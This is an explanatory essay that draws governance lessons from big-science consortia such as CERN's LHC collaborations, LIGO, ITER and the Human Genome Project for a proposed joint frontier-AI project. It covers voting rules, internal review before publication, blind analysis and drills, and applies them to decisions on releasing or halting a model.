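# Governance lessons from big-science consortia for building frontier AI models jointly

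## What is a big-science consortium, and why compare one with a joint AI project?

Big science is research that needs machines, budgets or workforces too large for a single university, and often for a single country. Examples include particle accelerators, gravitational-wave detectors, experimental fusion reactors and the first sequencing of the human genome. Institutions usually do such work through a consortium, in which several legally separate partners share a research project under an agreement. Each partner keeps its own staff and budget and answers to its own superiors. No partner owns the whole project, so they need a way to make decisions together.

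Institutions that want to build advanced artificial intelligence together face a similar problem. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of several billion within a few years. It proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computers and researchers to build such models. Those countries would also have to decide together whether a finished model was safe to release. Physicists and geneticists never faced that exact decision, but they had to settle what to publish, whether an experiment was safe and what to do about partners who fell behind, without an owner who could decide for them.

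### Four consortia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, builds and runs accelerators that collide particles at nearly the speed of light. Twelve states signed its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, which pay in proportion to national income. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

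At CERN, a collaboration is the group of institutes that builds and runs one experiment, and it is separate from CERN, the laboratory that hosts the experiment. ATLAS, which records collisions at CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), has over 5,500 members at more than 170 institutions in 40 countries, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. National funding agencies pay for most of an experiment like this. CERN itself paid for 20% of the LHC detectors, according to *CERN*, Gröniger-Voss's 2007 slides on the laboratory's legal status.

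LIGO uses two detectors, one in Louisiana and one in Washington State, to observe gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and Caltech and MIT operate it. Germany, Britain and Australia have made significant contributions to its Advanced LIGO project. More than 1,600 scientists take part through the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, according to LIGO's *GWTC-5.0* (2026). The collaboration is not based on a treaty. It already publishes jointly with its European and Japanese counterparts, Virgo and KAGRA, and the three plan to become a single consortium, IGWN, which should be fully operational in early 2027.

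The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. The project cost about $3 billion, according to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?*. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy paid for the work in the United States. The Wellcome Trust, a private medical charity, paid for it in Britain, according to Infoplease's *Human Genome Project*. The centres called themselves the International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium but did not form a separate legal entity.

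ITER is an experimental reactor being built in southern France to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could supply energy on Earth. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six about 9.1% each, according to ITER. Like CERN, it was established by treaty.

### What the partners sign and how they pay

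Most partners in an experiment commit themselves through a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what each will contribute, usually not enforceable in court. A typical one is CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002). (CMS is the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC.) Its preamble states that the memorandum is not legally binding, but that the signatories recognise the experiment depends on everyone keeping to it. Every LIGO group has its own memorandum, and the bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) require the group to report each year on what it did about the previous year's promises.

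Many of those promises are in kind, meaning that a partner contributes equipment or work instead of money. ITER's members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. CMS combines cash and in-kind contributions. Its partners normally pay the common running costs in cash, in proportion to how many of their scientists hold doctorates and qualify as authors on the collaboration's papers. An institute that built a component must also help supply the people who keep it working. In-kind contributions affect governance because the partner that built a part usually understands it best, so the others cannot easily replace that partner or overrule it on how the part behaves. In a joint AI project, the in-kind contributions would be computing time, data and engineers. A centre that lent its computers for training would be able to switch them off, whatever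 voting rights the agreement gave it.

### Three legal forms

These four cases include at least three governance arrangements, though people often speak of "the CERN model" as if it were one thing. The arrangements differ in who can sign a contract, who can give an order and whom an outsider can hold to account.

CERN and ITER are treaty organisations. States create such a body by agreement and give it legal personality, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court as a person can. According to ITER's *Status of Organization*, ITER can conclude agreements with states, obtain licences and start legal proceedings on the territory of all seven members. CERN has further protections. Gröniger-Voss explained that national courts have no jurisdiction over it, that it writes its own safety rules (though in practice it respects its host states' standards), and that no national authority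 may enter the site without the Director-General's approval. These protections are meant to stop any one member state from interfering, but they also leave anyone who doubts the organisation's judgement on safety with fewer places to complain. For a laboratory that trained powerful AI models, such protections would be a serious drawback as well as an advantage.

ATLAS, CMS and the LIGO Scientific Collaboration take the second form, a collaboration of institutes without legal personality. The *General Conditions Applicable to Experiments at CERN*, which CERN (2008) issued and has since updated, set out how this works at CERN. The parties to an experiment are CERN, as host, and each of the institutes that together make up the collaboration. The collaboration chooses a spokesperson, its scientific leader, to represent it externally, but the institutes or their funding agencies sign the memorandum.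 When CERN's purchasing service helps a collaboration order equipment, ownership passes at once to the institute for which CERN bought it. A collaboration can therefore have elections, a budget and, in the case of CMS, a formal constitution without being a legal person. CERN is usually both the host and a member institute, and the conditions require everyone to keep the two roles separate.

The Human Genome Project was a network steered by its funders. Each sequencing centre remained under its own country's law and answered to whoever funded it. The funders coordinated among themselves and wrote their agreements into the terms of their grants. This is the lightest of the three forms and the quickest to set up. Its weakness is that a funder has no power over a centre funded by someone else, because it can only attach conditions to its own grants or stop paying them.

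Real consortia mix these forms. According to LIGO's *Our Collaborations*, the laboratory that runs LIGO's detectors is also the largest member of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration. The collaboration reports to a four-person directorate, with two members from the laboratory's management and two from the collaboration's.

The distinction matters because people who propose a "CERN for AI" tend to have the treaty organisation in mind. Chatham House, the British policy institute, weighed the arguments for and against the idea and named the CERN Council, where member states vote as equals, as a possible protection against capture by large companies. The Council may offer that protection for the laboratory, but it does not decide what ATLAS announces about its data. *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments* (Wells, 2024) describes how each collaboration analyses its data jointly and publishes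 the results under its own name. The collaborations are therefore at least as relevant as the Council to anyone who wants to borrow CERN's way of deciding what to release.

### Joint AI projects and the decision they share

Institutions have so far tried or planned three kinds of joint AI project. The first is an open volunteer effort, in which researchers from many places contribute time and somebody donates the computing. The best-known example is BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. The second is a grant-funded consortium, in which a public funder pays universities, companies and computing centres to build a model, as the European Union does with OpenEuroLLM. The third is an intergovernmental or public-private laboratory with its own staff and computers, such as the planned European Future AI Initiative. These three kinds only roughly match the legal forms of big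 science. For example, a public-private laboratory might be an ordinary company with governments among its shareholders.

None of these projects has produced a frontier model, so a joint one is still a proposal. Single companies build the strongest models of 2026. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that in October 2025 American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, while China controlled 15% and Europe 5%. Advocates of a joint model have some reason for optimism about resources, since the same essay counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But more money would not settle whether the partners could govern what they built.

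A joint AI project has to make release decisions and risk decisions. A release decision determines who may use a model and in what form. The developer can keep the model for internal use, run it on its own computers and give others access over the internet, or publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, because anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. A risk decision determines whether to train, continue, restrict or stop in view of possible harm. It can arise long before anyone proposes a release, for instance when a half-trained model does something its developers did not expect.

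In a consortium, partners with different interests have to make these decisions jointly. A university may want to publish, because its researchers build careers on publication. A government may want to use the model in its own ministries and keep it from rivals. A company will think about products, and a computing centre has to justify the months of machine time it gave up. By the time they decide, all of them have spent heavily and want results that justify it. Most of the people a bad decision would hurt have no part in making it. A decision is credible if outsiders with different interests have good reason to trust it, because of who made it, what evidence they used and what checks they were under.

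### Four tests of a credible decision

Independence of the judge comes first, because the other checks achieve little if the people applying them gain from a particular answer. At CERN, committees of independent international experts review each proposed experiment and its later progress. A board chaired by CERN's Director-General then approves or rejects the experiment, as Wells described. Unlike the reviewers, the people who decide are mostly insiders. This compromise is common because those who know a project best are usually the ones who built it. An AI consortium would find independent judges even harder to get, since few people outside the leading companies have worked on frontier models. The test is whether somebody without a stake in release made the judgement, or at least could have blocked it.

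The partners should also agree, before the results are in, on which tests the model must pass, what counts as failure and what they will do if it fails. Otherwise a group that has already spent its budget can respond to a bad result by deciding that the threshold was too strict. CERN's expert committees do something similar when they compare an experiment's progress with milestones set at its approval. The analogy is imperfect because the milestones for a detector are well understood, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for. The partners would therefore also need to agree in advance on a rule for handling surprises.

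To have real power to stop a joint project, somebody needs more than a right to object; they need the practical means to halt the work when others want to go on. CERN has this power over an experiment mainly because it owns the site and supplies the particle beams. The memorandum adds little, since no court would enforce it. Under its General Conditions, CERN agrees to the installation of equipment only if the equipment meets its safety rules. A detector weighing thousands of tonnes in a cavern under CERN's control cannot run without CERN. Model weights, by contrast, are easy to copy. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes that countries share the expense of training and then deploy the model independently. Each country would presumably hold a copy, and the consortium could stop the model only if every holder agreed to switch it off. Partners who want to keep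 a joint power to stop would have to decide before training begins who will hold the weights.

The last test is whether there is a public record that includes dissent. Outsiders should be able to read what the judges decided, on what evidence, and who disagreed and why. A collaboration that publishes under one name does not necessarily provide such a record, since a joint paper looks the same whether its authors agreed or were split. This matters less in physics, because other scientists can examine the data and correct a mistaken result later, but publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. If the record shows the objections, a reader can at least judge whether the majority answered them. An AI consortium could not publish everything, because some test results would also serve as instructions for misuse, so somebody outside it would have to see the full record and confirm that the public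 version was fair.

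## Who decides what in a large physics collaboration?

Governments run CERN through its Council, which sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, the laboratory's chief executive. Universities and research institutes run an experiment there through its collaboration board, the assembly of member institutes that holds final authority inside the collaboration. The Council and the Director-General control the site and the accelerator, and the board controls the detector and the data, so neither side can do any physics without the other.

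### How governments run the laboratory

Under CERN's convention, each member state may send two delegates to the Council but has one vote. Because contributions depend on national income, a large economy pays many times as much as a small one for the same vote. The Council revises these contributions every three years and may cap any one state's share of a programme's cost.

Delegates usually arrive with a national position. In Britain, officials from the science ministry and the research council sit down with particle physicists before each round of Council meetings and try to agree on a British line, according to UKRI's *UK Committee on CERN (UKCC)*. (UKRI is the country's public research funder.)

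The majority that the Council needs depends on what it is deciding. With 25 member states, the convention's rules work out as follows.

| Decision | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Simple majority of states present and voting | 7, if only the quorum of 13 attends and all of them vote |
| Budget | Two-thirds of states present and voting | 9, on the same attendance |
| Starting a new programme, or appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all member states | 17 |
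| Admitting a new member | All member states | 25 |
| Amending the convention | Written acceptance by all member states | 25 |

A state that abstains on an ordinary matter isn't counted, so a decision can pass with fewer than seven votes. On a new programme, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against, so nine states can block the programme without casting a vote against it. If only some members take part in a programme, any decision about it that needs two-thirds of all members also needs two-thirds of the participants.

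A joint AI project that copied these rules would have to choose which decisions need the large majority. The requirement can protect the public or the project, depending on what happens when the partners fail to agree. If 17 of 25 partners had to approve a release, any nine could prevent it, but if the same majority had to approve a halt, any nine could keep the model running.

The convention also suspends a state's vote once its arrears exceed the total it owed for the current year and the year before. A two-thirds majority of all member states can restore the vote if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

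The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states that pay them promise not to try to influence them. The Director-General attends the Council without a vote. These rules make it harder for a single state to sway a technical judgement. They do less to counter the laboratory's own interest in seeing its projects go ahead, which the staff share.

### How institutes run an experiment

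ALICE, which studies collisions between heavy atomic nuclei at the LHC, has about 2,000 members. The ALICE Collaboration's *ALICE Constitution* (2024) sets out its rules. Institutes join, and individuals take part through their institutes. A new institute pays an entry fee of at least 50,000 Swiss francs. After that, it contributes to running costs, computing and shifts in proportion to the number of its members with doctorates.

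An institute with at least three such members has one vote on the collaboration board, and smaller institutes can combine to reach three and share a vote. Students and early-career researchers elect three representatives, who each have a vote. As in the Council, members who pay more do not get more votes, and the same is true in ATLAS. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Join as an Institution* puts the yearly charge for running the experiment at around 10,000 francs for each author with a doctorate. An institute with 100 of these authors therefore pays about a million francs a year and one with five pays about 50,000, but each has one vote.

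ALICE sets high thresholds for almost everything. With 90 voting members, for example, the board can do business only if at least 45 attend and the votes in the room, including proxies, total at least 60. Most decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 40 if 60 are cast. Abstentions count as votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Admitting or suspending an institute, removing a leader and amending the constitution all need two-thirds of everyone entitled to vote, or 60 votes regardless of attendance. If only 60 votes are present, a single vote against defeats the motion.

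The same higher threshold applies to votes by email and to motions on subjects the voting rules do not mention. This rule is cautious for a physics experiment, where leaving things as they are seldom hurts anyone. In an AI consortium, an unforeseen danger would probably fall outside the voting rules, so the partners would find it harder to act on than a routine matter.

ALICE's board elects the spokesperson for a single three-year term. The winner needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round. If no candidate reaches that threshold, the search starts again and the current spokesperson may stay on in the meantime. CERN's management must endorse the choice before the new spokesperson takes office, which gives the host laboratory a veto over who leads ALICE. The spokesperson must live near the laboratory and may not represent any country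 or institute while in office. Any clause of the collaboration's constitution that breaks CERN's regulations is void.

Formally, the board has complete power inside the collaboration, covering building and running the detector, analysing the data and publishing the results. But the spokesperson chooses which decisions to refer to it, and also has the final say on the smaller management board, which meets every month. Any member of the full board can request an agenda item, and the full board can review the managers' decisions. Members can only raise problems they know about, though, so the spokesperson's choice of what to refer matters a good deal.

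An institute that loses a vote can appeal only to the board that outvoted it. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014), written for one of the LHC experiments, lets funding agencies that cannot settle a dispute among themselves go to arbitration through the President of the CERN Council, but requires institutes to use the collaboration's own procedures. An outvoted institute would presumably need to persuade its funder to take up the case.

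### How ATLAS and CMS differ

ATLAS and CMS, the two largest LHC collaborations, also give institutes equal votes but choose their leaders differently from ALICE. The CMS rules below come from *The CMS Constitution* (2015), which the collaboration has since revised. The majorities for ATLAS come from Kluge's undated comparison of the LHC experiments' election rules, made while commenting on ALICE's constitution.

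| | ALICE | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Institutes with three or more PhD holders, plus three junior members | Every full member institution | Institutes with three or more physicists who pay running costs |
| Spokesperson's term | Three years, once | Two years, renewable once | Two years, once |
| Votes needed to win | Two-thirds of votes cast | A majority, or two-thirds for a second term | Half of votes cast, or a run-off between the top two |

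ALICE's rule prevents a narrow majority from imposing a leader on everyone else, but it risks a failed election. CMS favors getting a result on the day, so the candidate with more votes in a run-off wins, even with less than half. However, if more than 20% of ballots are blank or spoiled, the matter goes to the election committee, which can recommend starting again. CERN has a say earlier in CMS than in ALICE, because it has to agree to the candidates before the vote.

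CMS also separates leading the experiment from deciding what its institutes discuss. The spokesperson must submit all important decisions of the management board to the collaboration board. The collaboration board's chairperson decides whether a matter raised in any other committee deserves the board's attention. The chairperson should hold no other significant post in CMS and should normally come from an institute other than CERN. An AI consortium would have good reason to copy this arrangement, because the person in charge of a training run is the first to hear of a worrying test result and has the most to lose if the partners discuss it.

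Under the 2015 rules of the CMS Collaboration, a new institute had to wait a year before it could vote. CMS currently has three lesser kinds of membership, including one for groups that provide engineering or computing and may have no interest in analysing the physics. These groups can speak at board meetings through their team leaders but cannot vote. The equivalent in a project to train an AI model would be to deny the computing centres a vote, which they would be unlikely to accept.

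### Why leaders look for agreement before a vote

The CMS board is supposed to vote only when discussion has failed. If it cannot reach a consensus, it sets a later date for deciding, and all members receive the arguments in writing. At that later meeting the board takes up the matter again and votes if necessary, and the option with the most votes usually wins. In 2015 the board's chair team told new members that final decisions were typically by consensus (CMS Collaboration, 2015). SND@LHC, a smaller experiment at the LHC, has a similar rule that decisions are made by consensus whenever possible and otherwise by majority vote (SND@LHC Collaboration, 2024).

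*How do Large Collaborations Work* (Nordberg, 2022) describes how ATLAS handles hard choices. Managers cannot dictate, so they coordinate and steer. Specialists break a problem into parts, and working groups develop alternative solutions and propose the one they think best. The collaboration makes the hardest decisions as late as the schedule allows. The collaboration board then approves what the collaboration will do, and the funders approve the money.

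Collaborations work this way for practical reasons. Most of the detector comes from institutes as in-kind contributions, under memoranda that no court would enforce. If a bare majority chose one group's design for a component over another's, the collaboration would still need the losing group's engineers, and it could not order them to work hard on a design they thought was wrong. It is better to spend some extra months persuading them. During that time the groups also keep building and testing prototypes, and the results may settle the argument before anyone has to vote.

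Nordberg works at CERN and plainly admires the culture he describes. He also co-edited *Collisions and Collaboration* (2011), a study of ATLAS, with the management scholar Max Boisot and others. His account is good evidence of how leaders in ATLAS think decisions should work, but weaker evidence of how those decisions felt to people whose institute conceded.

Consensus has drawbacks that matter more for AI than for physics. Delay is safe while a detector is being designed, but much less so when people are already using a model that some partners think is dangerous, unless the partners have agreed to suspend its use while they talk. Consensus can also hide disagreement, because partners who give way after a long discussion may leave no record of their objections. CMS partly addresses this by writing down the arguments, but the document goes to the board, so it does not give outsiders the public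 record of dissent that a credible decision to release a model would need.

### What outsiders check

Two outside bodies regularly examine an LHC experiment. One looks at the science and the schedule, and the other looks at the money.

Independent experts on the LHC Experiments Committee, or LHCC, review the science of the LHC experiments. CERN set up the committee after a March 1992 meeting where groups of physicists presented their first ideas for experiments, according to CERN's *LHC Experiments Committee (LHCC)*. Wells recounts that CERN received four proposals for general-purpose detectors. Two merged to become ATLAS and another became CMS. The committee makes recommendations to CERN's Research Board, and the Council makes the final decision when it approves the laboratory's five-year plan.

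Once construction starts, the LHCC, an outside committee, can expose a problem but does not normally fix it. According to *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Wells, 2022), when a component runs into technical difficulty, an internal review looks for the cause and starts repairs, and the LHCC flags the failure. The spokesperson then negotiates a new solution and reports to the funders.

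Those funders meet twice a year as the Resources Review Board. According to the 2014 memorandum, each experiment submits its budget proposals in spring, a Scrutiny Group appointed by the board reviews the estimates over the summer, and the board votes on the budget in the autumn. The board approves both the size of the common costs and how the partners share them. If the funders cannot agree, the last agreed arrangement continues, so a deadlock over money does not by itself shut down the experiment. The board also has a say over who joins. In ATLAS, a new institution needs the Resources Review Board's endorsement as well as a vote of the collaboration board.

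This oversight is serious, and it catches the failures big physics projects are prone to, such as late components and underestimated costs. It does not extend to approving the results. Each collaboration reviews its own papers, using procedures described in the next section. A joint AI project could therefore have similar expert reviewers and attentive funders without anyone outside the project checking its decision to release a model.

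The reviewers come from outside CERN's management, but they are less separate from the laboratory than the word "independent" may suggest. CERN's Director for Research and Computing appoints the LHCC's chairperson, who then suggests the other members to the director, according to CERN's *Categories of Membership*. The same director chairs the Resources Review Board.

### Where influence departs from the rules

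A collaboration's constitution shows who is entitled to decide but not whose opinion carries weight, and there is some evidence that the two differ.

A board representing early-career scientists in ATLAS surveyed members in 2019 and 2020 about how people were appointed to positions. The ATLAS Collaboration's *JENAS* (2020) reports that members were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elected posts, but not always with that of posts filled by individuals, such as analysis subgroup leaders and the contact people for each analysis. These appointees rank far below the spokesperson but organise much of the work that leads to a published result. Physics coordinators call for nominations for subgroup leaders and then choose them in consultation with management. The survey measured what members thought of the process, so it does not establish that anyone misused it. ATLAS said it was determined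 to improve.

Time in office is another source of influence. ATLAS now limits its spokesperson to two terms of two years, but Peter Jenni held the post from October 1992 to February 2009, at first jointly with Friedrich Dydak, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS Management*. He served for almost the whole time the collaboration was designing and building its detector. Somebody who leads a project for 16 years gets to know its institutes and its old arguments, and this knowledge probably gave him more influence than any formal power did. Such continuity may well have helped ATLAS finish, but it would be a more doubtful benefit in a project that needed its leader to stay open to stopping.

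Sociologists have also found that particle physicists rely heavily on informal ways of deciding. *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007), by Wesley Shrum, Joel Genuth and Ivan Chompalov, compares dozens of multi-institution projects in physics and neighbouring sciences and sorts them into four types. Bureaucratic projects, at one end of the range, had clear lines of authority. Particle physics experiments were typically "participatory", with members taking part in decisions and leaders having little power to command. This suggests that the style of ATLAS and CMS is unusual even within big science, and that an AI consortium could not count on reproducing it by copying their constitutions. However, the book predates the LHC's start-up, and the experiments it covers were much smaller than ATLAS and CMS.

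Karin Knorr Cetina observed physicists at CERN for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). Like Nordberg later, she described how they put off choosing between rival technologies while the competing groups continued their tests. She also found that they relied on conversations among colleagues to judge whose work they could trust. A group with a strong reputation could therefore have more influence than its one vote gave it. This is often good, since reputation in physics is usually related to being right. But newcomers and outsiders are not part of those conversations and cannot easily check what the insiders concluded.

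People also move between the experiments and the bodies that oversee them. Fabiola Gianotti was the ATLAS spokesperson from 2009 to 2013 and later became CERN's Director-General, who chairs the Research Board. The CMS spokesperson, Gautier Hamel de Monchenault, left early to become Director for Research and Computing, and Anadi Canepa took over at CMS in January 2026, according to the CMS Collaboration's *CMS welcomes new management for 2026-2028* (2026). The Director for Research and Computing chairs the meetings of the experiments' funders and appoints the experiments' scientific reviewers. These moves are not evidence of favouritism, and a laboratory would be foolish to exclude the people who know most about running a large experiment. In an AI consortium, few people would be qualified to review the work, and many of them would likewise have worked for one of the partners or hope to.

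## How do collaborations decide what to publish, and what happens when members disagree?

Papers from a large physics collaboration list everyone who qualifies as an author, including many people who did none of the analysis. Those people are willing to sign because colleagues have checked the result several times. These internal reviews are the closest thing in big science to a decision about releasing an AI model, because in both cases the people who made something decide together whether outsiders should see it.

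### How a result becomes a paper

The ALICE Collaboration sets out its procedure in an annex to its constitution. Physicists who think they have measured something new first write an analysis note, which only members see and which contains everything a colleague would need to reproduce the work. The conveners, who coordinate research on that topic, appoint a small committee to review the analysis while it is under way. The physicists then present their result at a meeting open to all members. If the conveners and the collaboration's Physics Board agree that the result deserves a paper, the conveners choose a committee to write it.

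Once a draft is complete, ALICE's editorial board appoints internal referees from across the collaboration, including some who are not experts on the topic, to examine the analysis and the text. When the referees and the board are satisfied, the whole collaboration gets ten working days to comment, and the board asks up to five institutes to read the draft in detail. The writers respond and revise the draft, which then circulates for at least another five working days, mainly so that members can check whether the writers dealt with their objections. After the referees and the board review it a final time, CERN has a week to comment and approve. The board then submits the paper to a journal and posts it online.

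Even if nobody objects, these periods add up to about four weeks, not counting the time referees and writers need to work on the draft. Members do not vote at any step. The spokesperson makes the final decision in any dispute, and the management board, which the spokesperson chairs, can approve a faster procedure for a particular paper in exceptional circumstances. An AI consortium should be wary of copying that exception, because the release under the most commercial or political pressure would also be the easiest to describe as exceptional.

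*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz et al., 2020) describes a similar procedure at ATLAS in detail. ATLAS sets up an editorial board for each paper when the physicists formalise their goals, before they write a draft. The board can decide that the analysis is not worth publishing in the proposed form. The ATLAS spokesperson or a delegate has to sign off every paper, whereas ALICE's spokesperson needs to step in only when people disagree.

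At CMS, three reviewers take over once an analysis has passed its working group. The CMS Collaboration acknowledged in 2011 that discussions at this stage can get very heated. The analysts freeze their documentation two weeks before they ask for approval, so that everyone comments on the same version. An AI consortium would need a similar rule for the model itself. If the developers kept training it during the review, they would release a version that the reviewers had never tested.

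In all three experiments, the people who approve a paper before outsiders see it belong to the collaboration or, at ALICE, to its host laboratory. Journals later send the paper to outside referees. Junk and Lyons (2020) say in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that these referees often come from rival collaborations and sometimes find problems that thousands of authors may have missed. The result is usually public by then, so outside review at that stage would come too late for an AI model whose weights the partners planned to publish.

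### Blind analysis and rival experiments

Reviewers can catch a wrong calculation more easily than a bias in the many small choices behind a result. Physicists have to choose which collisions to count, which corrections to apply and which faulty data to throw away. If they can see the result while they choose, they may favour choices that make it more exciting, without meaning to. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the method is final.

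Physicists can avoid seeing the result while they develop an analysis by working on simulated data, or on real collisions in which they do not expect to find the effect. For a precise measurement, the software can add a secret number to the result and subtract it at the end. Before they look at the real result, or "open the box", the collaboration must agree to accept it without changing any step of the analysis. If reviewers find that somebody tuned the analysis to enlarge the result, the collaboration discards the data used for the tuning and uses new data. Particle physicists also agree in advance to claim a discovery only if the odds that known processes alone would produce such a strong signal are below about one in 3.5 million.

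Junk and Lyons give an example of what blinding can do. In 1981 an experiment at Stanford reported that 14 of 39 measurements on small metal spheres showed a fraction of an electron's charge, a hint of free quarks, which almost all other searches had failed to find. The experimenters had decided which runs to accept while looking at the results. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each measured charge until they had made all those decisions, and the experiment published no further results. It is hard to explain this except by bias in the original finding, though it is not proof.

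Agreeing on a model's tests and pass marks in advance would serve the same purpose in an AI consortium. Junk and Lyons acknowledge that blinding relies on good faith, because members of a collaboration could often look at the hidden data. A consortium with a release date to meet would do better to let someone else hold the test questions. Collaborations also have separate groups that calibrate the detector for everyone, so the people hoping for a particular result don't control the instruments that measure it.

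Blinding cannot reveal a fault in the detector itself. This is one reason CERN runs two general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, on the same accelerator, the LHC. They use different technologies, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to affect both, and each has an incentive to release its results first. In July 2012 both announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle the LHC's designers most wanted to find. Each keeps its unfinished results from the other. According to Junk and Lyons, collaborations even avoid sharing committees of statistics experts, because members suspect that a rival's advice would make their own results look weaker.

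Several teams can make the same mistake. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence for a particle made of five quarks, and six more supported them over the next couple of years. Larger studies then found no sign of it, and physicists concluded that this particle does not exist. Many of the early teams had looked at their data before choosing how to select it, and some had estimated the background poorly. If an AI consortium had two teams test its model separately, their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they used different methods and neither saw the other's findings until both had finished. If both ran the same public benchmarks, they would mostly repeat each other's mistakes.

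### LIGO's secret test of its own procedure

The LIGO and Virgo collaborations were looking for gravitational waves, which nobody had ever directly detected. Some earlier groups had claimed too much, and it was unclear whether any amount of evidence would satisfy hundreds of sceptical colleagues. In 2009 the collaborations therefore agreed to let about five members secretly add fake signals to the detectors' data. Everyone else, including most of the top management, had to treat any signal as real.

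The secret team might also add no fakes. For a similar test in an earlier run, *Blind Injection*, a set of planning slides from the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, proposed drawing the number of fakes at random, with a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. If the analysts had known a fake was coming, they could have assumed the first strong signal was the fake and relaxed.

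A strong signal arrived on 16 September 2010. Nine people discussed it on a conference call for about half an hour, then alerted telescopes to look for a matching flash of light. Over the next six months, the collaborations estimated that noise would produce a similar signal only once in 7,000 years, and they drafted a paper. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the analysis, recall arguments over every word. Some colleagues wanted to claim a detection, some wanted to claim only evidence, and others wanted to wait for more signals. They compromised on the wording "Evidence for the Direct Detection".

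A separate detection committee checked the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 members met in a California hotel, with about 100 more online, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. The director of the LIGO Laboratory then opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. The analysts had placed it in the wrong part of the sky and misjudged what kind of objects had merged. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the secret team had caused these errors by using old software with two bugs. When the analysts allowed for the bugs, they recovered the right values.

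The drill showed that the collaborations could find a signal of the expected kind, check it and agree on what to say. It also let them settle on a standard of evidence before a real discovery was at stake. It could not show that they would reject a false alarm, because the data did contain a signal, although a planted one. It also did not test how they would handle a signal that nobody had predicted. Everyone who voted yes knew that opening the envelope would reveal a mistake before it reached the public, which must have made it easier to agree.

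The real signal came on 14 September 2015, during a trial run in which the collaborations had decided not to plant fakes. The analysts still checked for an official fake, and then for one planted by a disgruntled colleague. They reused the 2010 checklist and adapted the old detection committee. Kanner and Weinstein remember those days as surprisingly calm and credit the drill. But members still disagreed about how much evidence was enough. Some again wanted to wait for a second signal, and nearly everyone agreed to publish only after a probable one arrived on 12 October. The collaborations announced the discovery in February 2016, after a journal had accepted the main paper.

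An AI consortium could also hold a drill, but it should test whether the partners are able to refuse to go ahead. A few trusted people could give the reviewers a model with a hidden dangerous ability, or add a false but alarming test result to the file. The drill would show whether the reviewers noticed and whether the partners stopped. As at LIGO, nobody else should be able to tell a drill from a real problem, and some review periods should contain no drill.

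On 17 March 2014 a smaller team, which ran the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole, announced at a press conference that it had seen traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Its paper had not yet gone through peer review. Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern in the sky, and the team behind Planck, a European satellite, had the best measurements of that dust but had not yet released them for the patch of sky BICEP2 observed. In September 2014 the Planck team showed that dust might account for the whole signal. The two teams then combined their data, and in early 2015 they reported no significant evidence of the waves.

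BICEP2's scientists measured the pattern correctly but were wrong about its cause. More internal review might have made them word the claim more cautiously, but it could not have given them the satellite data. Similarly, the developers of an AI model could test it thoroughly and still misjudge the danger because a competitor or a security agency held the relevant evidence.

### When members refuse to sign

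The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos that CERN sent 730 kilometres through the ground. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter. The collaboration had about 160 members in 30 groups. On 23 September 2011, it announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. If true, this would have contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity.

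OPERA's members had argued about the announcement earlier that month. According to Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, proposed posting a paper online and presenting it at seminars, then submitting it to a journal. A majority voted in favour. Several group leaders wanted more checks first, which might have taken months, and about ten senior members left their names off the paper. One check required a very precise measurement of the cabling in the timing system.

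Ereditato argued that OPERA had done everything it could and should let others look for the mistake. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign, replied that outsiders could not check many of the things most likely to be wrong. Her argument applies just as well to AI, because outside experts can test a model's behaviour once it is public but may know little about how the developers trained it or which earlier tests it failed.

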